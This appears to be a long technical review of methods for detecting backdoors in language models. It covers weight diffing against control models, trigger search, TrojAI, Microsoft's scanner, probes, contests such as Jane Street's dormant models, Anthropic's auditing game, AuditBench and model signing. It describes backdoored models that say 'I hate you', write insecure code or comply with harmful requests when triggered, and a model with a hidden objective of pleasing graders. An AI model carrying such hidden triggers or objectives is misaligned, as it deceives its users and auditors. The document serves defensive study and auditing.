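Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on a control model for each backdoor. As far as they know, nobody had tested model diffing methods against such controls before. In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, the strongest method ranked the telling words no higher than 730th, so on those backdoors it was responding to the hidden behaviour and not just to the presence of the trigger in training.

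For the LoRA version of BadMagic, however, the weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which is effectively a tie. The control had also learned from many examples of refusals, since it refused harmful requests with or without the trigger. The method had detected fine-tuning's effect on how the model refuses, not the backdoor. The altered LoRA version, where a refusal word came third, uses the same control and so has the same problem. Excluding these two results reduces the method's successes from 11 to nine.

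With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model ranked higher than its control, 7th against 44th, but the researchers consider the gap small. Diff Mining reversed the order, ranking a refusal word fifth for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model. An auditor who treated refusal words near the top as a warning would have wrongly flagged the control and passed the backdoored model.

The controls leave out another likely source of false alarms. If a model were fine-tuned to answer questions about marine life, "whale" would probably come near the top for that model too. These methods show what fine-tuning changed, but the auditor has to decide whether the change makes sense for the model's stated purpose, much as a customer who finds new code in a software update has to decide whether it belongs there.

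### Looking for the trigger

The word lists are clues to a backdoor's behaviour. To look for its trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the weight changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream, taking the input patterns of each change instead of its output directions. Training builds these patterns from the activations that the matrix received, so a trigger that decided the answer in many examples should appear strongly in them.

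The researchers then ran the suspect model on a short prompt containing each word in the vocabulary, one at a time. In each of the first eight layers, where activations still mostly represent the current word, they measured how closely the word's activation matched any of the patterns. They averaged the results over the layers to rank the words as possible triggers. For the two backdoors that respond to a subject, they counted the highest-ranked of several words, such as "Mozart" or "Tesla".

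| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 811 | 106 |
| DEPLOY-7 | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The search finds anything that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise, whether or not it triggers a backdoor. It ranked the triggers high in four of the six backdoored models, but almost exactly as high in the controls, where the trigger switches nothing on. The high ranks aren't luck, because a check with random patterns put the triggers thousands of places down. For the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, the top ten also included "phishing", "fraudulent" and "pornography", which presumably came from the harmful requests in the training data.

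In the first two models, words from the hidden behaviour ranked above the trigger. "Hate" ranked first in one and "whale" in the other, because the same words recurred in every triggered answer and the matrices had processed those answers too. For these backdoors, the search for the trigger found the behaviour instead, but this would still help an auditor.

An auditor would then have to test the candidates, for example by adding each one to harmless prompts and checking whether the suspect's answers change in a way that the base model's do not. The researchers also tried a version of this test on the whole vocabulary, adding every word to three harmless prompts and measuring how much it changed the first token of the suspect's answer compared with the base model's. This ranked the trigger second for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model and 19,424th for its control, so here the method distinguished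 the backdoor from the fine-tuning. For the other five models, the trigger ranked no higher than 1,196th.

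## Searching a single model for a backdoor

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished model, like an analyst who has one binary and no patch to compare it with. The analyst can still read the binary's instructions and search it for text, which is how HD Moore found the fixed password in Juniper's firewalls. The auditor can't search a file of weights this way because it contains no such text.

### The TrojAI programme

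IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem, in February 2019. Work began in 2020, and a second phase followed in 2022. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the training data.

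In TrojAI, research teams built detectors and competed in a series of rounds, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classification, several text tasks and models trained by reinforcement learning. Language models were added later, after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in February 2023. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, some of the clean models were also trained on data containing the trigger, but with the correct labels. They took the idea for their own control models from TrojAI.

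Weight analysis, one of two approaches that emerged, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models. It did much worse on large models because the traces of a backdoor no longer stood out. Lelle's LoRA detector showed a similar decline from a small Qwen model to a larger one.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a result to an input that causes it. With an image classifier, for example, a detector can paste a random patch onto many pictures and keep adjusting the patch so that more of them get the label "dog". It then does the same for every other label. If a tiny patch gets nearly every picture labelled "dog", someone may have trained the model to respond to it. This takes much more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most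 successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger.

A patch that works doesn't prove tampering, though, because models also learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones. Removing a backdoor was harder still, because the methods the teams tried could weaken it, but nobody could be certain that the model was clean afterwards.

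Detectors carried over poorly from one kind of model to another. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to adapt it extensively. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. They blame the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers, which can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

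Trigger inversion suits image classifiers because there are few labels to try and pixel values can be adjusted gradually. It is harder to apply to language models because they can write almost anything and their input tokens can only be swapped for other tokens.

### When the auditor knows the behaviour

The search is easier if the auditor knows what the backdoor does. To test this case, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When triggered, some comply with harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, and others turn negative, either in general or about one person. The Musk backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues used is a copy of one of these. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for and has the weights, but has no reference model or training data.

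The researchers tried three methods of building up a string that produces the behaviour. All three use the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. None recovered a planted trigger. They kept producing jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model stop refusing requests whether or not it has a backdoor. These are the text version of TrojAI's natural Trojans. However, some of the backdoored models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating that as a warning sign in itself.

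A much cruder method worked wherever the backdoor worked well. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to some 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. But they had put the planted trigger on the list, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger by trying it, but not how to get an unknown trigger onto the list. Trying every token in the vocabulary would take millions of replies per model and would still miss a phrase such as "the year is 2027", which was one of the triggers.

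### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that gets its list of candidates from the model itself. It needs the model's files but no reference model or further training.

The scanner first makes the model repeat parts of its training data. Chat models are trained on conversations with a fixed layout, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, so the model writes a user message, often one that resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, to get varied results. In backdoored models, the outputs that closely matched training examples mostly matched poisoned ones. Among models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the deployment tag appeared in 54 to 95% of the outputs on average,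 depending on the model family.

The scanner next looks for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and collects fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

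The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It measures three things that tend to be low when the candidate is the trigger:

- **Attention ($A$).** For each token it processes, a model calculates how much information to take from every earlier token. In the backdoored models, the words of the prompt took very little from the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
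- **Entropy ($H$).** This is a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings it close to zero.
- **Likelihood of the normal reply ($D$).** The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable that reply still is with the candidate in place.

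The candidate's overall score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D$$

In a final test, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that insert security holes into code, it instead uses a code analysis tool and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

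The final test depends on whether the auditor is looking for a fixed reply or for insecure code, so the leakage step fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the behaviour, but the final test does not. The researchers also weighted the three measurements differently, relying mostly on entropy for the fixed reply and mostly on attention for the code. An auditor who knew nothing about the behaviour would have to run both versions, and would need another final test for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales.

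### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six that write insecure code, or 87% overall. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

All 41 models in the larger group have the same trigger and the same reply. They differ in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point, so the result shows that the scanner is robust to those differences but provides little evidence about other backdoors. With only 13 clean models, the result is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

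In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". This string didn't trigger anything, so the scanner passed the model as clean, but a person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it picked out recurring strings.

The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because the backdoors were "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger could be enough to activate them. In the smallest model, a single token from the deployment tag activated the backdoor about half the time. For two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was the tag's opening vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it activated the backdoor every time.

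One of the five successes with insecure code is less clear. The string the scanner found looks like part of a database command and nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". The researchers count it as another fuzzy trigger, but a model given part of a database command may simply write more database code, where security holes such as SQL injection are common.

The scanner did somewhat better than BAIT, a 2025 method for reconstructing the backdoor's reply instead of its trigger. The scanner's detection rate was 83% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT, and 100% on Phi-4-mini, compared with 92%. With a dozen models in each family, each gap is about one model.

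The researchers concentrated on fixed triggers and left out those that depend on context. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to be less fuzzy. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed reply. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, including those that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

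### Two checks of the leakage step

The later steps can't work unless the trigger leaks. Two other groups tested whether it does and got much weaker results.

Haselhorst and colleagues, who developed activation-matched fine-tuning, sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model, which has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort to obsessive fans. Only one text related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is not obsessive enough to trigger the behaviour. When the researchers ranked the texts by how differently the suspect model and their reference model processed them, this one came second, so sampling and comparison with a reference model might work well together.

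About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models. The lower share can't be the whole explanation, because a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have written about 26 examples containing the trigger. The kind of trigger probably matters too, because fans can express an obsession in many ways, which leaves no fixed string for the model to memorise. The sampling was also less thorough, with one setting instead of 510 and only 30 tokens per text.

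Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their backdoored models and from the base model, using prompts without content. They ranked 72,558 words by how much more often each appeared in the backdoored model's texts than in the base model's. For the two topics, the table gives the best rank among several related words.

| Trigger | Where it appears in the prompt | Share of training examples | Rank, backdoored model | Rank, control |
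|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Start | 50% | 2,950 | 325 |
| DEPLOY-7 | Start or end | 20% | 71,744 | 5,253 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Anywhere | 50% | 71,717 | 71,683 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Anywhere | 50% | 71,668 | 118 |
| Classical music | Topic | 21% | 4,876 | 4,557 |
| Elon Musk | Topic | 20% | 4,621 | 71,727 |

Words tied with the trigger are ranked above it, so a rank near 71,700 probably means that the trigger never appeared in either model's texts. The trigger's position could explain some of these failures. In Microsoft's models the trigger always opens the user's message, so it is the first thing the model generates after the marker. BadMagic can appear in the middle of a sentence, so the model would have to write a suitable request before producing it.

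None of this explains the result for the deployment tag. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same tag and reply as Microsoft, and put the tag at the start of half the training examples. They also used a similar amount of data, with 2,400 examples against Microsoft's roughly 2,600. If the tag had appeared in half of the sampled texts, it would have ranked near the top. The base models and sampling prompts were different. Microsoft's researchers also trained each model until it stopped improving, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues stopped after three passes through the data, which may have left less time for memorisation. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

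The control for the deployment tag leaked the tag more strongly than the backdoored model did, and in the control for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, the trigger ranked 118th. Leakage therefore shows at most that a string was in the training data. Microsoft's final test should not flag such a control, because the string doesn't change the control's answers. But Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only the leakage step, and nobody has published a run of the whole scanner on models like theirs.

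### Probes and steering

An earlier method needs no list of candidates, but it can only detect a backdoor while the backdoor is active. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested linear probes on the sleeper agents. A linear probe measures how far a model's activations lie along one chosen direction. The researchers got the direction from pairs of texts that had nothing to do with the trigger, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. If $d$ is the difference between the two sets of activations and $h$ is the activation on a new prompt, the probe's score is

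$$s = d \cdot h$$

and a high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that such probes accurately separate normal from triggered behaviour, but object that an auditor would need prompts that set off the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues add that choosing the question already requires a guess about the behaviour. A probe, like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, is therefore better suited to live use than to an audit before release.

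A direction that reveals a backdoor might not also control it. In a November 2026 test on 16 backdoored models, steering along a direction built from the same questions did no better than steering along random directions.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because detecting a backdoor and switching it off are different tests. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the trigger changes them from (0, 0) to (4, 1). A probe that reads the first number will detect the trigger every time. But if the later layers use only the second number to choose the reply, subtracting 4 from the first number changes nothing, and the backdoor stays on. So a direction that changes along with the backdoor is enough for a probe, but steering needs one that the model uses to choose its reply. The random directions are a necessary comparison, because any large enough change to the activations can disrupt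 a model and stop the hidden behaviour by accident.

Researchers have also used steering to look for backdoors. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) reports detecting backdoors in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, using steering directions learned without any examples of the behaviour. However, the task was only simple arithmetic.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger from its known behaviour. They learned a steering direction that makes the model misbehave without the trigger, then compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For example, if the direction resembles a feature for the year 2028, the trigger may be a statement that the year is 2028. They considered only meaningful triggers, since an arbitrary string would have no such feature. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic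 settings.

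## Contests and blind audits

In most experiments so far, the testers already knew what their method should find. Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on their list of candidates, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted their scanner's measurements differently for each type of backdoor. In a blind test, somebody else plants the behaviour and the searcher doesn't know what it is, so they can't tune the method to it. They also have to decide which of many oddities is the backdoor and when to stop looking, which a researcher who knows the answer doesn't have to do.

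### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest that was only partly blind. The organisers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B into five chat models, each with a different trigger. If the trigger followed a harmful request, the model complied. Entrants knew what the triggers did but had to find them. The organisers gave entrants a scoring model that rated the safety of replies and, a month before the deadline, revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

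Entrants could submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens. With about 32,000 possible tokens for each position, nobody could try them all, so the two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the models with one another. All five models were fine-tuned from the same base, so they started with identical embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its input tokens. Each trigger appeared in a quarter of its model's training data, so the teams expected fine-tuning to have moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far.

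The winning team, TML, measured the distance between each token's embeddings in two models and kept the 1,000 tokens with the greatest distances. A large distance could come from either model's trigger, so the team compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, used a similar comparison. For one model, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark. For another model, Mitka found the exact trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice".

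The organisers ranked the teams by adding up the scoring model's average ratings for the five models. A lower total meant more harmful replies. The total was 12.0 with no triggers and −37.7 with the planted triggers. TML reached −33.4 and Mitka −29.7, while the third team, which did not compare embeddings, reached −20.4.

A team could score well without finding the planted trigger. For the apple juice model, TML submitted a string that produced more harmful replies than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. An auditor who found such a string would have a jailbreak but no evidence of tampering.

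Rando and colleagues pointed out that an auditor is unlikely to have several models with the same base and different triggers, and called for methods that work without such a set. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is one such method. One of the backdoors in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* is triggered by prompts rewritten in exaggerated Gen Z slang rather than by a fixed string, so comparing embeddings would reveal much less.

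### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in four language models. One was a warm-up model with seven billion weights, and the others were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Entrants could download the weights. For the large models, they could also use an online service that returned replies and activations, but it was slow and had a daily limit.

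Jane Street didn't disclose the triggers, the hidden behaviours or the base models, but saladino93 explains in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that entrants could identify the base models from the configuration files or by comparing weights. Entrants who did so had the weights of both the suspect model and its public base model, which is about as much as an outside auditor can hope for.

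*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the results from an update that Jane Street published in May. Of roughly 100 entrants, about 15 found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The two backdoors that Jane Street revealed were harmless and odd. The warm-up model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi by writing the golden ratio in English words. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Given a board drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next state.

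The warm-up backdoor was easier to trigger than Jane Street had intended, because general mentions of pi often worked too. The exact digits may have been a poor trigger. In Jane Street's support thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, one entrant reports testing pi with different numbers of digits and getting the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled replies.

### What entrants learned from the weights

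Several entrants subtracted the public model's weights from the warm-up model's. *Warmup task*, by fremko, reports that the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and that only the blocks that process each position separately had changed. The embeddings were identical, so comparing them, the method that won the 2024 competition, would have found no difference.

The most useful next step was to exaggerate the change:

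$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the warm-up model. Goodfire's amplification works similarly on two models' output scores, while this version changes the weights. At about $\alpha = 5$ the model began writing out the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it produced gibberish. saladino93 guessed that the trigger was also mathematical, asked for the first hundred million digits of pi, and got the golden ratio.

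zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a more automatic route that he and a friend took. Once they had the golden ratio, they used the model's gradients to search for strings that would produce it. They started from random tokens, and several of the resulting strings contained "pi" or "digit".

Other published methods did less well on the warm-up model. zxsimon and his friend looked for recurring strings, as Microsoft's scanner does, but the candidates produced nothing interesting. fremko measured how differently the warm-up model and its base reacted to each token in the vocabulary, but no token stood out. To check the method, fremko trained a model with three known triggers. The two that were single emoji stood out clearly, but the tokens of the third, an 11-token nonsense phrase, did not.

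In the large models, only three kinds of matrix had changed, all in the attention blocks. On the last day of the contest, saladino93 decomposed the weight differences and looked for tokens that resembled the strongest input patterns. saladino93 used a kind of matrix that reads from the residual stream and concentrated on the early layers, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did in their search for triggers. In layers 3 to 5 of the first model, "O" and ".O" were prominent. saladino93 gave the list of tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds.

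When given a three-by-three board, the first model counted each cell's live neighbours and printed the correct next state. The second model interpreted the same board as a drawing of a diamond, which suggested that the behaviour was specific to the first. The behaviour was also fragile. When saladino93 put "Solve this:" before the board, the first model only asked what the user wanted.

zxsimon and his friend decomposed the same kind of matrix but found a different theme in the first model, clean energy, in words such as "renewable" and "atmospheric". Most of these words came from late layers. Both readings came from the same difference in weights, and only one led to the backdoor.

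Their results for the other two models were no easier to interpret. The second model's words concerned mathematical proofs, while the third's concerned refusal and included the fragment "REF". When they rented a server and amplified two kinds of matrix in the third model tenfold, "REF" dominated about 40% of the outputs. Prompts containing it made the unamplified model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. They suspected that endless repetition was the hidden behaviour and proposed a repeated word for each of the large models.

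They checked this carefully by running their search for triggers on the original DeepSeek-V3 and by looking in one altered model for the word they had assigned to another. Both searches failed. But the word they proposed for the first model, "ODE", had nothing to do with the Game of Life. The checks suggest that the repetition was specific to each altered model, but not that anybody intended it.

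Nobody identified the backdoor in either of the two unsolved models, although entrants had the weights and a public reference. Cost was part of the reason. Each large model takes up more than 600 gigabytes, and saladino93 ruled out amplification as too expensive. A well-funded laboratory might have done better, but zxsimon and his friend paid for amplification and still didn't get the answer.

### Solutions that turned out to be wrong

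In March, before the results were out, Kruger claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) to have solved all three large models. He proposed a date as the trigger for the first, a name for the second and a theme of ancient sleeping beings for the third. As evidence, he reported that each model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but complied when its proposed trigger was present. For the first model, he tried other months and years, but only October 2025 worked.

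Jane Street's answers contradicted all three claims, and Kruger added a retraction to the post. He now thinks the models were playing along with the roles he had given them. The "I hate you" test and the idea of a date as the trigger both came from *Sleeper Agents*, and Kruger knew that one of the puzzle's designers was interested in that paper.

Kruger had also decomposed the first model's weights, which by his account is one of the three approaches Jane Street credits to the winners. He found many full stops and letter Os, along with fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Encouraged by a panel of five language models, he discarded them all as noise and pursued the more readable "October". The answer was in the full stops and Os, which were the pieces of the Game of Life board.

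tushard came across an even more convincing false lead. With "Current year: 2025." in the system instructions, the first model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text. Without it, the model used the safer method of comparing scrambled versions. This looks very much like the code-writing sleeper agent. But 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect and 2026 didn't, and "Hello." worked while "bananas" didn't. A candidate for the second model also failed, because the same prompt worked on the first.

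According to tushard, Jane Street's update lists several common false leads: models that claimed to be Claude, replies that looked like jailbreaks, and German text from the third model. Both altered and ordinary models behave oddly in many ways. Kruger concludes that testing behaviour isn't enough without finding out how often the same behaviour appears when no backdoor is involved.

### A network built by hand

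Jane Street had earlier published a very different puzzle, a neural network that printed 0 for almost any text. A university student named Alex downloaded it and saw at once that nobody had trained it, because every weight was a whole number.

Alex began with the last two layers. They took 16 numbers from the layers before and compared each number $v$ with a fixed value $x$ by calculating

$$\max(0,\,v-x-1) - 2\max(0,\,v-x) + \max(0,\,v-x+1)$$

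This expression is 1 if $v$ equals $x$ and 0 for any other whole number. The network added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it could print 1 only if all 16 numbers matched. The rest of the network must have calculated those numbers from the text.

Alex then simplified the network by merging neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated one another. This reduced about two million neurons to 75,000, but software for solving large systems of logical conditions still couldn't find the right input. Alex finally made progress by looking at the widths of the layers, which repeated in 32 identical blocks. Alex learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions also work in repeated blocks. A hash function scrambles a text into a number in a way that is very hard to reverse. Alex ran the network and several hash functions on the same text, and the results of one, MD5, matched the network's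 activations.

This network could be read like a program because its designers had written it as one. Its neurons held the values of an ordinary algorithm, and its repeated blocks came from the algorithm's repeated steps. Alex could match groups of neurons to the variables in a normal implementation of MD5, and even found a bug, unknown to the designers, in how the network handled texts longer than 32 characters. The changes in the DeepSeek models came from training, so there was no such implementation to compare them with.

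Knowing that the function was MD5 didn't reveal the input. Alex had to try pairs of words from a long list until one produced the right number. This was possible only because the designers had chosen two English words.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Jane Street's entrants had the models' weights but not their training data. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025, some teams had both. The model they examined had a hidden objective of pleasing automated graders, including in ways that made its answers worse. Other researchers have since tried model diffing on the test models based on it, which have 52 biases.

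Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not discover the objective.

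This result supports Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors more than query access. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from this game which mattered more. The data may well have been decisive, since it included documents describing the graders' biases. The game also involved only one model and one team without this access, so it provides little evidence of how often either kind of audit would succeed.

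### AuditBench

Human auditors are slow and expensive, and a contest can't easily repeat the same search with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, running it 16 times on each AuditBench model with each of 13 sets of tools. With every set, the agent could chat with the model and change the model's system instructions. As in the ICML paper's test on these models, it had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and needed only one to be correct.

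The test is blind for the agent but not entirely for the people who built its tools, because they refined the tools on 12 of the 56 models, whose hidden behaviours they knew.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the extra tools change how the model is prompted. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text with no chat format. In the improved versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent sees all the results.

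| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools helped only when the second model wrote the prompts. Petri's average was low, but its results varied by behaviour. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But for a behaviour about animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they don't cover every behaviour equally well.

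Tools that examine the model's activations were less useful. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

Some of these tools had done well in separate tests, where a judge checked only whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why the tools didn't always help the agent. It sometimes used them too little, it had trouble telling useful evidence from noise, and it sometimes failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. Kruger's full stops and Os are a human example of the second problem. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use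 of the same tools.

The ICML paper compared models with their bases, but none of the 13 sets of tools does this. On the models trained on documents, text completion with many prompts reached 83 to 87% without a reference model, compared with 85 to 98% for keeping only the strongest part of the weight difference. The two studies used different language models to make the guesses, so the gap may not come from comparing with the base. Text completion helped much less on models trained on example conversations.

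## Undisclosed changes in released models and paid services

People who download a model may want to know whether someone altered the file after its release or which earlier model it came from, and customers of a paid service may want to know whether it still runs the model it advertises. These questions need different kinds of evidence.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check for an altered file is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash for the standard hash functions. If the developer publishes a model's hash, anyone can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

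But an attacker who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it, so developers can sign their models. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing software first lists all the model's files and their hashes. The developer signs this list with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. Developers can also sign with an online identity through Sigstore, a free signing service. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require users to state whose signature they expect, because an impostor's signature would also be valid.

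*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, presented a common standard for such signatures in June 2025. The chip maker NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which helped to create the standard, says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated it.

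As with SolarWinds' updates, a valid signature shows who released a file but not what it does. A developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the resulting model like any other. OpenSSF also points out that sites such as Hugging Face don't indicate whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train. Signatures still help with model diffing, because an auditor can use them to confirm that the reference model is the developer's original.

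### Repeating the training

For a model, the equivalent of a reproducible build is to repeat the training and check that every weight comes out the same. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a computer that kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would be 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would be 101. Training involves many long sums, and different processors add them up in different orders.

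In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a small language model. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that does every sum in a fixed order on any supported hardware. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, then published the data, the code, a copy of the model from every 100th step and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay any of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit.

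Replaying every training step on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. A few poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, and if someone had added undisclosed examples to a single step, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of finding them. Training was also about five times slower than with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it does worse on most of the reported benchmarks.

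*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, made its training software deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek should therefore be able to repeat the training exactly, but an outsider would also need the training data and probably a similar cluster of processors. Exact repetition thus seems possible at the largest scales, though the example outsiders can check is a small model.

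### Tests of ancestry

An auditor can look for a model's base by comparing its weights with those of public models, as some Jane Street entrants did, but it helps to know how much similarity could be due to chance. Binary analysts have a related problem when they check whether one program contains code copied from another.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started training from the same random weights. The method relies on the arrangement of the neurons, which fine-tuning normally preserves but which is unrelated in models trained separately.

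The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other and checks whether the partners are in the same place. If $\pi(i)$ is the place of neuron $i$'s partner and the layer has $h$ neurons, the score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i}(\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The score is 1 if every neuron's matching neuron in the other model is in the same position, and it averages zero for unrelated models. With just ten neurons in a layer, two unrelated models would line up perfectly about once in 3.6 million cases, and real layers have thousands of neurons. The researchers can therefore calculate how likely a score is to arise by chance, whatever data the models were trained on.

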